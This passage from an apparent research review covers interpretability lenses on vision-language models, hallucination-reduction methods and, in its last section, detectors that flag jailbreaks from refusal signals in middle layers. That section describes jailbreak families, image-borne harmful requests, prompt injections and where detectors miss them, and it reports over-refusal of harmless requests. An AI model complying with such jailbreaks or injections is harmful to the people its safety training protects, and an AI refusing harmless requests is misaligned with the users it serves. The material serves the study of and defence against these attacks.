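The reductions range from 28% to 56%. LLaVA's score on MME, a test of general visual and language abilities, rose slightly from 1,752 to 1,772. Its accuracy on POPE rose from 84.8% to 86.2%, though the researchers reduced λ to 0.01 for these short answers. VISTA is also fairly fast, generating 27.5 words or word pieces per second, compared with 35.0 for ordinary decoding and 17.3 for PAI.

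Lens readings inspired VISTA, but acting on them directly reduces hallucinations only slightly and can increase them. Most of VISTA's improvement seems to come from the steering vector, which involves no decoding. In a test that apparently used only the second intervention, the best mix of lens scores lowered CHAIR_S from 46.4% to 42.8%. Using only the layer just before the last, where content words rank highest, raised it to 62.0%, probably because promoting content words also promotes hallucinated ones.

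Steering also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues chose the steering strengths using 100 COCO pictures, and the captions' F1 score, which combines accuracy with coverage of real objects, fell when λ was too high. Some example captions also lose detail. MiniGPT-4's description of a tennis player shrinks from five sentences to three and no longer mentions her hat or ponytail.

Steering every word with the same strength may be part of the problem. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of each word in a response with and without the image, and found that the image made almost no difference for most words. Uniform steering still changed the probabilities of many words that didn't need it, including correct ones. They propose adjusting the strength at each word according to how much the image affects the prediction.

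### Blanking a few visual tokens

Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EAZY*, edit visual tokens without decoding them. Their method relies on attention at layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5, where an object's word directs more of its image attention to the object's own region than at any other layer. It works as follows:

1. Generate a caption and extract its object words.
2. For each word, find the five visual tokens that it attends to most.
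3. Set all of these tokens to zero at the language model's input and generate a second caption.
4. Treat any object that has disappeared as hallucinated.
5. Restore the other tokens, keep only those objects' tokens at zero, and generate the final caption.

In LLaVA-1.5, EAZY blanks an average of 9 of the 576 visual tokens, or about 1.6%. When captioning a picture of a fruit stand, LLaVA mentioned apples and oranges that weren't there. Blanking three tokens on a papaya removed both, and the new caption correctly mentioned kiwis. In this case, the logit lens decoded the three tokens as "apple" and "orange". But Che and colleagues found that the lens can't identify all the tokens responsible for hallucinations, and EAZY uses only attention to choose which to blank.

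On 200 COCO pictures chosen because LLaVA hallucinates on them, blanking the eight most attended tokens for an object removed about 80% of hallucinated objects and 10% of real ones. This difference fits Neo and colleagues' finding that information about a real object is redundant across its patches. Small objects have less redundancy. In one failed case, the method blanked a ball completely, and the caption no longer mentioned it. In another, the tokeniser had split "microwave" into three pieces, each with its own list of tokens to blank, and a real microwave at the edge of the picture disappeared from the caption.

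As a detector, EAZY classified 78.8% of objects in these pictures correctly, compared with 62.6% for internal confidence. On 500 ordinary COCO pictures, it lowered CHAIR_S from 49.6% to 38.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 55.8% to 26.6% in Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. Che and colleagues don't report recall or caption length for this test.

They estimate that misleading visual features cause 80% of hallucinations. They count a hallucination as visual if it disappears when heavy noise covers the image. But noise also shortens the captions, as they acknowledge, so a hallucinated object can disappear simply because the caption mentions fewer objects.

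Hallucinations also seem to change easily. After lighter noise, most of the hallucinated objects in the new captions were absent from the original captions. An important control would be to blank the same number of tokens elsewhere in the picture, which would show how much of EAZY's effect depends on which tokens it blanks.

The next table compares the three methods on LLaVA-1.5. Each study used its own 500 COCO pictures, so small differences mean little.

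| Method | What it edits | Use of decoded words | CHAIR_S before and after | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectAway | Visual tokens at layer 19 | To choose which objects to subtract | 52.4% to 42.0% (beam search) | Reading the visual tokens at every layer, then editing |
| VISTA | Caption positions at every layer | To adjust the final scores | 46.4% to 20.4% (greedy), 49.0% to 17.4% (beam search) | About 21% fewer words per second |
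| EAZY | About nine visual tokens at the input | None | 49.6% to 38.8% (greedy) | Two more captions |

VISTA has by far the largest effect, even when measured against the same type of baseline as ProjectAway. ProjectAway depends most on the readouts and has one of the two smallest effects. The methods also differ in what they edit and how strongly, so this doesn't prove that readouts are a poor guide.

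### Fewer errors or less detail?

PAI may lower its CHAIR scores by shortening captions. On Qwen-VL-Chat, it cut average caption length by 62%, according to *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025). *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports a similar drawback for its own steering method. Stronger steering reduces hallucinations, but too much also substantially reduces the number of real objects mentioned.

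In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in six other methods applied to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. In LLaVA-NeXT, methods that produced fewer hallucinations also tended to mention fewer real objects. The correlation between CHAIR_S and recall was 0.73, though it seems to rest on only seven points (the six methods and the original model). It also reflects two methods that made captions wordier, which raised both hallucinations and recall.

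Two of the six methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucinations without lowering recall. CEI comes from the study by Fazli, Wei and Zhu in the previous section. Members of the same research group developed both methods, so another group should repeat the comparison.

The methods didn't improve the models' general visual perception. On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the picture, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model improved fine-grained perception by more than one percentage point, and most made it worse. One method raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science and technology score by 10.4.

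### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of ProjectAway, VISTA and EAZY on current models. The reported gains from related steering methods on such models are modest. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a drop in CHAIR_S from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3. *Revis* (2026) reports a drop from 45% to 43% for Qwen3-VL at a caption length of 512 tokens.

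CHAIR becomes less reliable on these models. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) checked the 440 hallucinations that the standard script counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 pictures and found that 127 were the script's mistakes. It had treated the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a mention of a dog. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, only 9 of the 431 counted hallucinations were mistakes of this kind. Qwen3-VL's captions are also more than three times as long, which gives them more chances to include an error.

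These miscounts explain only part of the modest gains. Excluding them leaves 313 hallucinations, most of which Wang and Lai removed with their method, CLOSE. It pauses the caption whenever the model mentions a new object and asks the model separately whether that object is in the image. It combines the answer with the output of a small classifier of hidden states, trained without human labels. If an object ranks among the most doubtful, CLOSE deletes it, bans the word and lets the model continue. The user sets what share of objects to reject.

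| Model | Version | Hallucinated objects (without miscounts) | Real objects | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 422 | 1,232 | 1.00× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Question only, refusing 20% | 204 | 1,176 | 1.14× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLOSE, refusing 20% | 177 | 1,198 | 1.18× |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLOSE, refusing 50% | 13 | 826 | 1.20× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | 313 | 1,212 | 1.00× |
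| Qwen3-VL-8B | Question only, refusing 20% | 84 | 1,165 | 1.07× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CLOSE, refusing 20% | 67 | 1,173 | 1.07× |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CLOSE, refusing 35% | 14 | 1,027 | 1.07× |

At the 20% setting, CLOSE removes 58% of LLaVA's hallucinations and 79% of Qwen3-VL's, while the number of real objects mentioned falls by about 3%. CLOSE can also remove almost all the remaining hallucinations, but LLaVA then mentions a third fewer real objects. At the 35% setting, Qwen3-VL's captions mention 15% fewer real objects but are only 3% shorter, so the loss would be easy to miss if only caption length were measured.

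The logit lens plays only a small part here, as one of four signals that supply training labels for the classifier. Asking the model directly whether an object is present contributes the most. The probability of "yes" separates real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.68 for internal confidence in LLaVA, though the two results were measured on different pictures.

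CLOSE also checks every new object as the model writes it, including those that replace a deleted one. ProjectAway doesn't check its new caption, which may be why so many new hallucinations replace the old ones. Running the detector again on the edited caption would be a simple way to test this.

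## Does the model use what the readouts show?

The most effective hallucination methods in the previous section made little use of decoded words, so it remains open how much those words reflect the way a model reaches its answer. Experiments that change a model's internal states show that its answers depend on the visual tokens. It is less clear whether the answers depend on the particular direction that the lens decodes as "dog" or "red". Some decoded words also seem to be defaults unrelated to the picture.

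### Decodable, present and used

In the earlier example from Veikherman and colleagues, visual tokens on a plate in LLaVA-1.6-7B decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. Anyone who concludes from this that the model has registered a white plate and would use this to answer a question about its colour is making three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | For the plate | Evidence needed |
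|---|---|---|
| The word is decodable | "White" ranks high at the plate's visual tokens | The readout, compared with the rank of "white" in other pictures |
| The information is present | The tokens hold the colour of this particular plate | A readout or probe that changes when only the colour changes |
| The answer depends on it | The model uses this information to answer "white" | An edit to the information that changes the answer, when an unrelated edit of the same size doesn't |

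The plate example shows only that the words are decodable. As with "yellow" on a banana, "white" and "round" could come from what the model has learned about plates in general.

A text-only model gives a clear case of a word that is decodable but unused. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last word of the prompt from layer 23. They then replaced the state's direction with another state's, over 40 pairs of such questions. This produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases when done at the city's name, but in at most 8% when done at the last word.

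A hidden state can also contain information that the model uses but the lens cannot read there. When the model had to give a word's opposite or its French translation, swapping two words' lens directions changed the answer in at most 7% of cases. Copying in the other word's complete hidden state changed it in 80% to 88%.

### Wrong answers with the right evidence inside

Veikherman and colleagues wanted to know how often a wrong answer occurs even though the visual tokens hold the right one. They used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which annotators have recorded attributes that each object has or lacks. The questions ask for an object's colour, material or shape and list the options (11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes). Their probe, VELens, looks for evidence of an attribute such as "red" as follows:

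1. At every layer, apply the logit lens to the visual tokens inside the object's annotated box.
2. At each token, find the best rank among four spellings of "red" (with or without a capital letter and a leading space).
3. Calculate the share of the other colours' spellings that rank lower. If 36 of the 40 do, the token scores 0.9.
4. Average these scores over the box to get one number per layer.
5. Feed the numbers for all layers into a logistic regression trained on the annotations, which decides whether the evidence is there.

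A separate probe checks for the object, and VELens counts the evidence as present only if it finds both the object and the attribute. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing attributes an object has from those it lacks. All three methods use only the tokens in the object's box.

| Method | LLaVA: colour | LLaVA: material | LLaVA: shape | Qwen2.5-VL: colour | Qwen2.5-VL: material | Qwen2.5-VL: shape |
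|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Internal confidence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

VELens does much better than internal confidence, probably because it compares "red" with other colours and keeps the layers separate. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that shape is hardest because it depends on an object's outline, which no single patch contains. Single-layer versions of the probe showed no common depth at which evidence appears. In Qwen, material was already readable in the early layers, while colour became much more readable near the end.

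VELens found the correct evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues call these cases visual-utilisation failures and conclude that the main problem is using visual information, not encoding it.

### What the bounds mean

A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object's pixels, weakly enough that a person could still answer the question, and ran the probe again:

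lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without detected evidence) / (the same share after adding noise)

The published bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, the share without detected evidence is 15.6%, so the bound implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise (1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775). Blurring everything except the object gives an upper bound, but the blurring hardly changed the detection rate, so this upper bound is not very informative.

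The lower bound depends on the assumption that, when the evidence is truly missing, the probe detects nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy pictures. Nobody can check this assumption directly. For LLaVA, it means a false-alarm rate of at most 31%. If the real rate were 60%, the same calculation would give a bound of 61% instead of 77.5%.

The false-alarm rate could exceed 31% if LLaVA associates objects with their typical colours. If it recognises a plate but its visual tokens hold no information about the colour, "white" may still outrank the other colours, and the probe would produce a false alarm. Noise doesn't reproduce this situation, because it makes both the plate and its colour harder to recognise.

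Some of the errors may also be disagreements about labels. To shorten the list of options, the researchers merged similar attributes, so "beige" became white and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that doesn't call a stop sign triangular would be marked wrong. The probe could learn this convention from its training labels, but the model had no access to it, so its answer would count as a failure to use evidence. Applying VELens to the models' wrong answers would be a useful control, since a picture may contain evidence for both the labeled answer and the model's.

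To test more directly whether the model uses what the readouts show, the researchers increased attention from the text to the object's visual tokens about sevenfold. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without, but made about 5% of correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports their diagnosis, although objects with detectable evidence may simply be easier to recognise. Three quarters of the errors with detected evidence also remained, even though the researchers had supplied the object's location.

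### The lamp that wasn't there

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a blog post on the July 2026 experiment that fitted Jacobian lenses to CLIP, also covers hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When asked "Is there a lamp in this image?", the model said yes for all 39 pictures without a lamp. The table gives the median rank, out of 32,000 vocabulary entries, of several kinds of word at the visual tokens.

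| Word | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| "Lamp", absent but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent object not named in the question | 430 | 3,142 |

The model's visual tokens therefore distinguished the lamp from objects that were there, but its yes-or-no answers did not. Its preference for "yes" over "no" followed almost the same curve for present and absent objects, rising from about layer 13 and peaking around layer 20. But when asked "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", the model chose correctly for 38 of the 39 pictures with the options in one order and 37 with them in the other. The author concludes that the correct signal is in the model but a bias towards "yes" outweighs it.

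The two kinds of question need slightly different evidence, though. The model can choose between a lamp and a dog by comparing the support for each word, and the dog in the picture provides plenty. To reject the lamp, it needs some kind of threshold below which the support for "lamp" is too weak. The forced-choice result shows that the model can use its evidence for the dog, but not that it has a usable signal that the lamp is absent.

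Another problem is that the readings don't reflect the picture alone. The question came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to the word "lamp". This probably explains why "lamp" ranks higher than absent objects that the question didn't name.

The prompt may also have affected the answers. LLaVA-1.5 does far better on POPE than a model that always says yes, so its yes/no answers normally reflect the image. Repeating the lamp test with the question after the image would be a simple way to check this. The result comes from one author, one model and 39 pictures in 13 categories.

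### Swapping a dog for a cat

The same author edited the model's states by exchanging the amounts of two lens directions, such as "dog" and "cat", at the prompt and image positions. An exact exchange left the model about evenly split between the two animals. At 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, it switched to the cat. Exchanging two words unrelated to the picture had no effect at the same strength, so the switch wasn't just a result of disturbing the states.

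The edited captions mixed old and new information. A Dalmatian on a field became a cat with black and white spots standing on grass. Replacing "car" with "plane" produced a caption that described a plane in the sky but still had a white car in front of it. When a dog and a cup were side by side, the author could change the dog without affecting the cup.

These edits show that LLaVA responds to the directions the lens finds, but not that it needs them to recognise a dog in an ordinary image. Testing that would require removing the dog direction and checking whether LLaVA still mentions the dog.

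Huang and Wang ran both kinds of test on Qwen3-VL-8B with pictures of 50 national flags. Exchanging the single directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer about the country, but its answer about the capital remained Ottawa. Exchanging sets of directions that together reconstruct much of the state, including those for related words such as "maple", worked better. Five directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every answer about the capital.

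They then compared each flag with a plain grey picture. Restoring the country's 35 directions in the grey run recovered the correct capital in about 85% of cases. But only 15% of cases both passed this test and gave a wrong answer when the same directions were removed from the flag run. The directions were therefore usually enough to produce the answer but seldom necessary. Removing them spoiled even fewer answers in larger models.

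ProjectAway gave a similar result at the visual tokens. Subtracting a real object's vector there rarely removed the object from LLaVA's captions. Huang and Wang's edits seem to act at the position that produces the answer, so the two results concern different parts of the model. Both suggest that a decoded word captures only part of the information the model can use.

### Do errors leave evidence unused?

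In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined wrong answers to POPE's yes/no questions by decoding the last position of the prompt rather than the visual tokens. The correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. Zhang then copied states from other pictures into the model, which almost never corrected the answer, and concludes that the readable answer plays no causal role.

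LLaVA's middle layers may favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, in which case the answer read from them is not information about the picture. The middle layers gave "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where the models wrongly answered "no", but gave "no" in under 5% of cases where the models wrongly answered "yes", as we would expect from such a bias. Adding LLaVA's middle-layer scores to its final scores also corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers but none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. Zhang's counts for the other two models don't fit the same breakdown, so this explanation is less certain for them.

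The copying test has a more serious flaw. Suppose a model wrongly answers "no" about a picture with a dog. Zhang required the other picture to have the opposite correct answer, so the copied state came from a picture for which "no" was right. Even if that state completely controlled the output, the model would still answer "no". The lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence about whether models use such states.

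*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 493 colour examples that show objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. These pictures make a better test because a model can't get "blue" from what it has learned about bananas. In all ten models tested, probes could identify the colour after a tenth of the layers, with an AUC above 0.86. The probes were almost equally confident whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". This is strong evidence that the colour is present inside the model in many of the cases it gets wrong.

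To test whether the answer depends on it, they ran nine of the models on the blue banana and replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from a yellow banana. The answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one in the following share of cases:

| Positions replaced | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image only | 51–84% |
| Text only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

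The models clearly use colour information at the visual tokens. But this test replaces complete states, so it can't show whether the models use the direction the lens decodes as "blue". It is also of little use for studying errors, because if a model already answers "yellow", giving it the states from a yellow banana should not change its answer.

Replacing text positions can have little effect even when they carry useful information, because information can take more than one route through the model and a test that blocks or replaces one route can miss the others. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that paired patches at text positions had almost no effect on object recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B. However, when the text positions kept their original states along their whole path through the model, those positions alone gave the right answer for at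 least 81% of natural pictures.

The evidence that models sometimes fail to use visual information is fairly good. Besides the blue bananas, Huang and Wang cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which direct readouts of an image encoder solved visual tasks better than the complete model. The share of errors with this cause is less clear. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to strengthen the visual evidence by adding the average difference between recoloured and ordinary pictures to the hidden states, or by adjusting selected features. The best setting for each of three models removed a net 14% to 29% of its errors. The attention test by Veikherman and colleagues corrected about a quarter of the errors in which evidence had been detected. Both figures are far below 84%, though better interventions might correct more.

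The suspicion that a lens picks up associations is also justified for some words, such as LLaVA's default "yes" and possibly "white" on a plate. A more direct test would use a red traffic light whose colour the model names correctly. Researchers could remove the "red" direction from the light's visual tokens and, as a control, remove an equal amount of another colour's direction instead. If only removing "red" made the answer wrong, the model would be relying on what the lens decodes.

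## Do middle layers signal refusal when an image carries a harmful request?

Vision-language models sometimes comply with harmful requests that their developers trained them to refuse. A jailbreak is an input designed to make them do this. As with the wrong colours in the previous section, the model's middle layers may contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. They may favour words such as "sorry" even when the model goes on to comply, in which case a detector could flag the request before the model writes anything.

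Such a detector reads the last position of the input, just before the model begins its answer, not the image patches. This position can collect information from both the image and the text, so a refusal word there doesn't show which one caused it. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained linear probes on models' scores for the first word of the answer and found that the probes could recognise jailbreaks. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead applied the logit lens at every layer and looked for refusal words, which requires no training.

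### Scoring the refusal words

Jiang, Gao and colleagues started their list of refusal words with common ones from a model's replies to harmful requests with images. They then decoded the last input position at each layer and added any new refusal-related words from the top five words, repeating this until few new ones appeared. The final list has 20 vocabulary entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "warning".

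Other entries, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", describe a dangerous subject more than a refusal, so a high score may mean only that the model has detected the subject.

At each layer, the method compares z, the list of logit lens scores for the whole vocabulary, with a list r that has a 1 for each of the 20 words and a 0 everywhere else:

F = (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

F is high when the 20 words score well relative to the whole vocabulary. It is usually small because the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Even if each of the 20 words scored three times the root-mean-square score of all entries, F would be only about 0.075.

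The researchers use six harmful and six harmless example prompts to choose a range of layers. For each layer, they subtract the average F of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones. The range runs from the first to the last layer where this difference is larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range is layers 16 to 29.

The table shows an invented model with six layers.

| Layer | Harmless examples | Harmful examples | Difference | New request A | New request B |
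|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The difference at the final layer is 0.02, so the chosen range is layers 3 to 5. The trapezoidal rule averages the values at each pair of neighbouring layers and adds the averages. Request A gets (0.03 + 0.04)/2 + (0.04 + 0.02)/2 = 0.065, and request B gets 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector flags only A, although the two requests have the same score at the final layer.

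In real models too, the difference tends to peak in the middle layers and shrink towards the end. Jiang, Gao and colleagues think that the later layers dilute the safety signal as they balance it against giving a relevant response. A simpler explanation is that many refusals begin with "I'm sorry", so the last layers should favour "I", which isn't on the list.

### Results on the original tests

The next table gives the AUC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest and FigTxt contain only text. The harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench and FigImg come with images, many of which show written text. GradSafe, which analyses gradients, was the strongest of the seven other detectors in the published table.

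| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average | GradSafe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

HiddenDetect had the highest AUC on every dataset and model. The choice of layers matters most for FigImg, where a separate test gave 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 (chance) without the chosen layers.

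The image results may be too optimistic. The harmless pictures come from MM-Vet, a general test of visual abilities, so they differ from the harmful ones in format as well as content. Some of the six harmful examples used to choose the layers also contain the same kind of text in the image as the test sets. The format difference is smaller in FigTxt, where half of the harmless questions copy the step-by-step format of the harmful ones, and the AUC in LLaVA was still 0.976.

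There is also some evidence that the chosen layers affect refusals. Jiang, Gao and colleagues increased the weights of LLaVA's layers 16 to 29 by 20% and gave the model harmless questions containing alarming words. The number of refusals rose from 33 to 49. They don't report making the same change to other layers, so the effect may not be specific to layers 16 to 29.

### When only the picture is harmful

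When a request is written inside an image, the test partly measures whether the model can read it. The harder case is an innocent question that becomes harmful because of what the picture shows. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% when the image did.

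They then compared pairs of requests that shared the same harmful image and underlying intent, but one stated the harm in words and the other used innocent wording. Following HiddenDetect, they plotted the pairs along a refusal axis at a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The innocent wording produced a much weaker refusal signal in both models. So the signal HiddenDetect relies on is weak inside the model too when only the image conveys the harm.

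The model often detects the dangerous object, though, and still responds unsafely. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the risk in the picture, and in 63% it responded to the risky content without identifying the danger. A detector that searched the visual tokens for dangerous objects might catch some of the second group, but it would also flag many harmless pictures of knives and medicines.

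Xiao and colleagues also used LatentLens to find visual tokens with harmful meanings. These tokens received 2.98% of the attention to the image, while harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to the text. The researchers conclude that the model attends too little to visual risks. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image usually has far more tokens than a short question, so each token's share is smaller.

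*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models, and its results support the distinction between written and visual harm. Nine of the models refused less than 26% of the time when given a harmful image with a harmless question. With a neutral prompt, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for natural harmful images and from 61% to 100% for images of harmful text. High detection rates on images of text may therefore be poor predictors of detection rates on photographs.

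### Do images delay the signal?

Jiang, Gao and colleagues report that refusal scores peak in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak includes a generated image. They attribute the extra delay to combining the image with the text, and link later peaks to more successful jailbreaks. However, direct requests with a matching image kept high scores throughout the layers. An image alone doesn't seem to suppress the signal, and the jailbreaks' indirect wording may matter more.

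Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their linear probes separated harmful from harmless inputs with over 90% accuracy by layer 4, whereas text-only models typically need about ten layers. They suggest that visual information makes the safety signal appear earlier.

The two methods measure different things. A probe can use any difference between the inputs, while HiddenDetect finds a signal only once the state resembles particular output words. The probes' task may also have been easy. Their harmful examples were instructions and their harmless ones were questions about pictures, so a probe could succeed by telling an instruction from a question.

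Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, offer a third comparison. Their detector also reads the last input position, but it compares the hidden state with those of about 65,000 labelled examples instead of decoding words. At each layer, it calculates the share of harmful examples among the nearest neighbours, and it averages these shares over a range of layers. The best ranges on validation data were:

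| Model | Number of layers | Best range for text | Best range for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 0–16 | 17–33 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 32 | 0–15 | 8–15 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 24 | 12–23 | 18–23 |

No single depth works for every model, but the range for images starts later than the range for text in all three, which fits a delay. The evidence for a delay is weak because the text and image sets contain different kinds of attack and the researchers tried only seven ranges.

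### False alarms

XSTest checks whether a system overreacts to safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. HiddenDetect's AUC is lower on XSTest than on FigTxt in all three models. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the XSTest AUC is 0.762, so a harmless request gets a higher score than a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

A detector that looks for refusal words can wrongly flag harmless requests, because the models themselves sometimes refuse them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to innocent wording that appeared alongside harmful content in the safety training data. In text-only models, rejected harmless requests had hidden states closer to those of this wording than accepted ones did. A refusal-word detector would probably flag many of the same requests. XSTest has no images, and neither HiddenDetect nor the two later detectors seems to have been tested on a version with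 them, which could, for example, pair a picture of a kitchen knife with a question about chopping onions.

The AUC also may not show how well a detector performs at a practical threshold. In tests by Liang and colleagues, HiddenDetect caught an average of 49% of jailbreaks in LLaVA-1.6 at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests were jailbreaks, the detector would catch 49 and flag 999 harmless requests, or about 20 false alarms for every jailbreak caught.

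Thresholds don't transfer reliably either. Azov and colleagues set theirs to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% on validation data, but SALLIE with Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of new harmless images, including 37% of those from one small dataset.

### Unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak

Liang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on five families of jailbreaks. Some rearrange or disguise the request, and others make small changes to the image's pixels. The harmless questions come from SEED-Bench in the first four columns of results and from MM-Vet2 in the last.

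| Model | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC | Average AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Average AUC with MM-Vet2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 49% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 9% | 0.82 |
| CogVLM | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 50% | 0.82 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score the jailbreaks as safer than the harmless questions. Both cases involve a jailbreak family that encodes the request, so the model has to reconstruct it. Perhaps the model hasn't done so by the last input position, in which case the middle layers would not yet contain much that could trigger a refusal signal.

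The choice of harmless questions also has a large effect, raising the average for Qwen2.5-VL by 0.14 and lowering it for CogVLM by 0.12. Liang and colleagues used only one layer for each of these models. The trapezoidal rule gives zero for a single layer, so they must have scored them differently from the published method.

Their own detector trains a probe at each layer on undisguised requests, then flags any input whose pattern of probe outputs differs from that of harmless inputs. Its average AUC was 0.9999 in all three models with SEED-Bench and 0.97 to 0.98 with MM-Vet2. It transfers better than HiddenDetect across these five families. These near-perfect scores may also reflect the difference in format between harmful instructions and ordinary visual questions. Testing the detector on harmless instructions in the same format as the harmful ones would help control for this.

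Azov and colleagues found an even larger drop for HiddenDetect at their strict threshold. It raised no false alarms on harmless images, but it missed all 200 FigStep images they tested, which come from the same source as FigImg. This is compatible with an AUC of 0.85, because a detector can rank most requests correctly and still score every jailbreak below a strict threshold. HiddenDetect also missed most prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. These needn't mention anything dangerous, so there is less reason to expect refusal words.

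SALLIE with Phi-3.5 caught all 646 image attacks in the test, but it also raised the 11% false alarms. With Gemma-3, it missed all 140 images from one set of injections that it had caught with Phi-3.5. Simply asking GPT-4.1 Mini whether an input was an attack gave the best overall F1 (0.93, against 0.87 for SALLIE with Phi-3.5), but SALLIE did better on images (0.96 against 0.85).

Gan et al. (2026), in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, also train a detector, using selected neurons, and report very few false alarms and good transfer to new attacks. These later methods still read hidden states before the answer, but none depends on a list of refusal words.

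### Dependence on safety training

A refusal-word detector can work only if the model has learned to associate harmful requests with refusal. A model without safety training might recognise a dangerous request without refusal words such as "sorry" appearing at any layer. Azov and colleagues suggest differences in safety training as a possible reason SALLIE works poorly with SmolVLM2, but that model also differs from the others in size, architecture and training data. Running HiddenDetect on one model before and after safety training would test this more directly.

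The way a model begins its answers can also affect the refusal signal. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied the logit lens to text-only reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. In the deep layers, words such as "Okay" rose to the top and refusal words fell, whether or not the model eventually refused. HiddenDetect might avoid this problem because it uses middle layers, but its layer range would need checking on each reasoning model.

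Finally, these detectors need access to the model's internals. An outside user who sees only the most probable next words can't calculate the refusal score, because refusal words are rarely among them. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that only 2% to 3% of its refusal words appeared in a typical list of the top 20.
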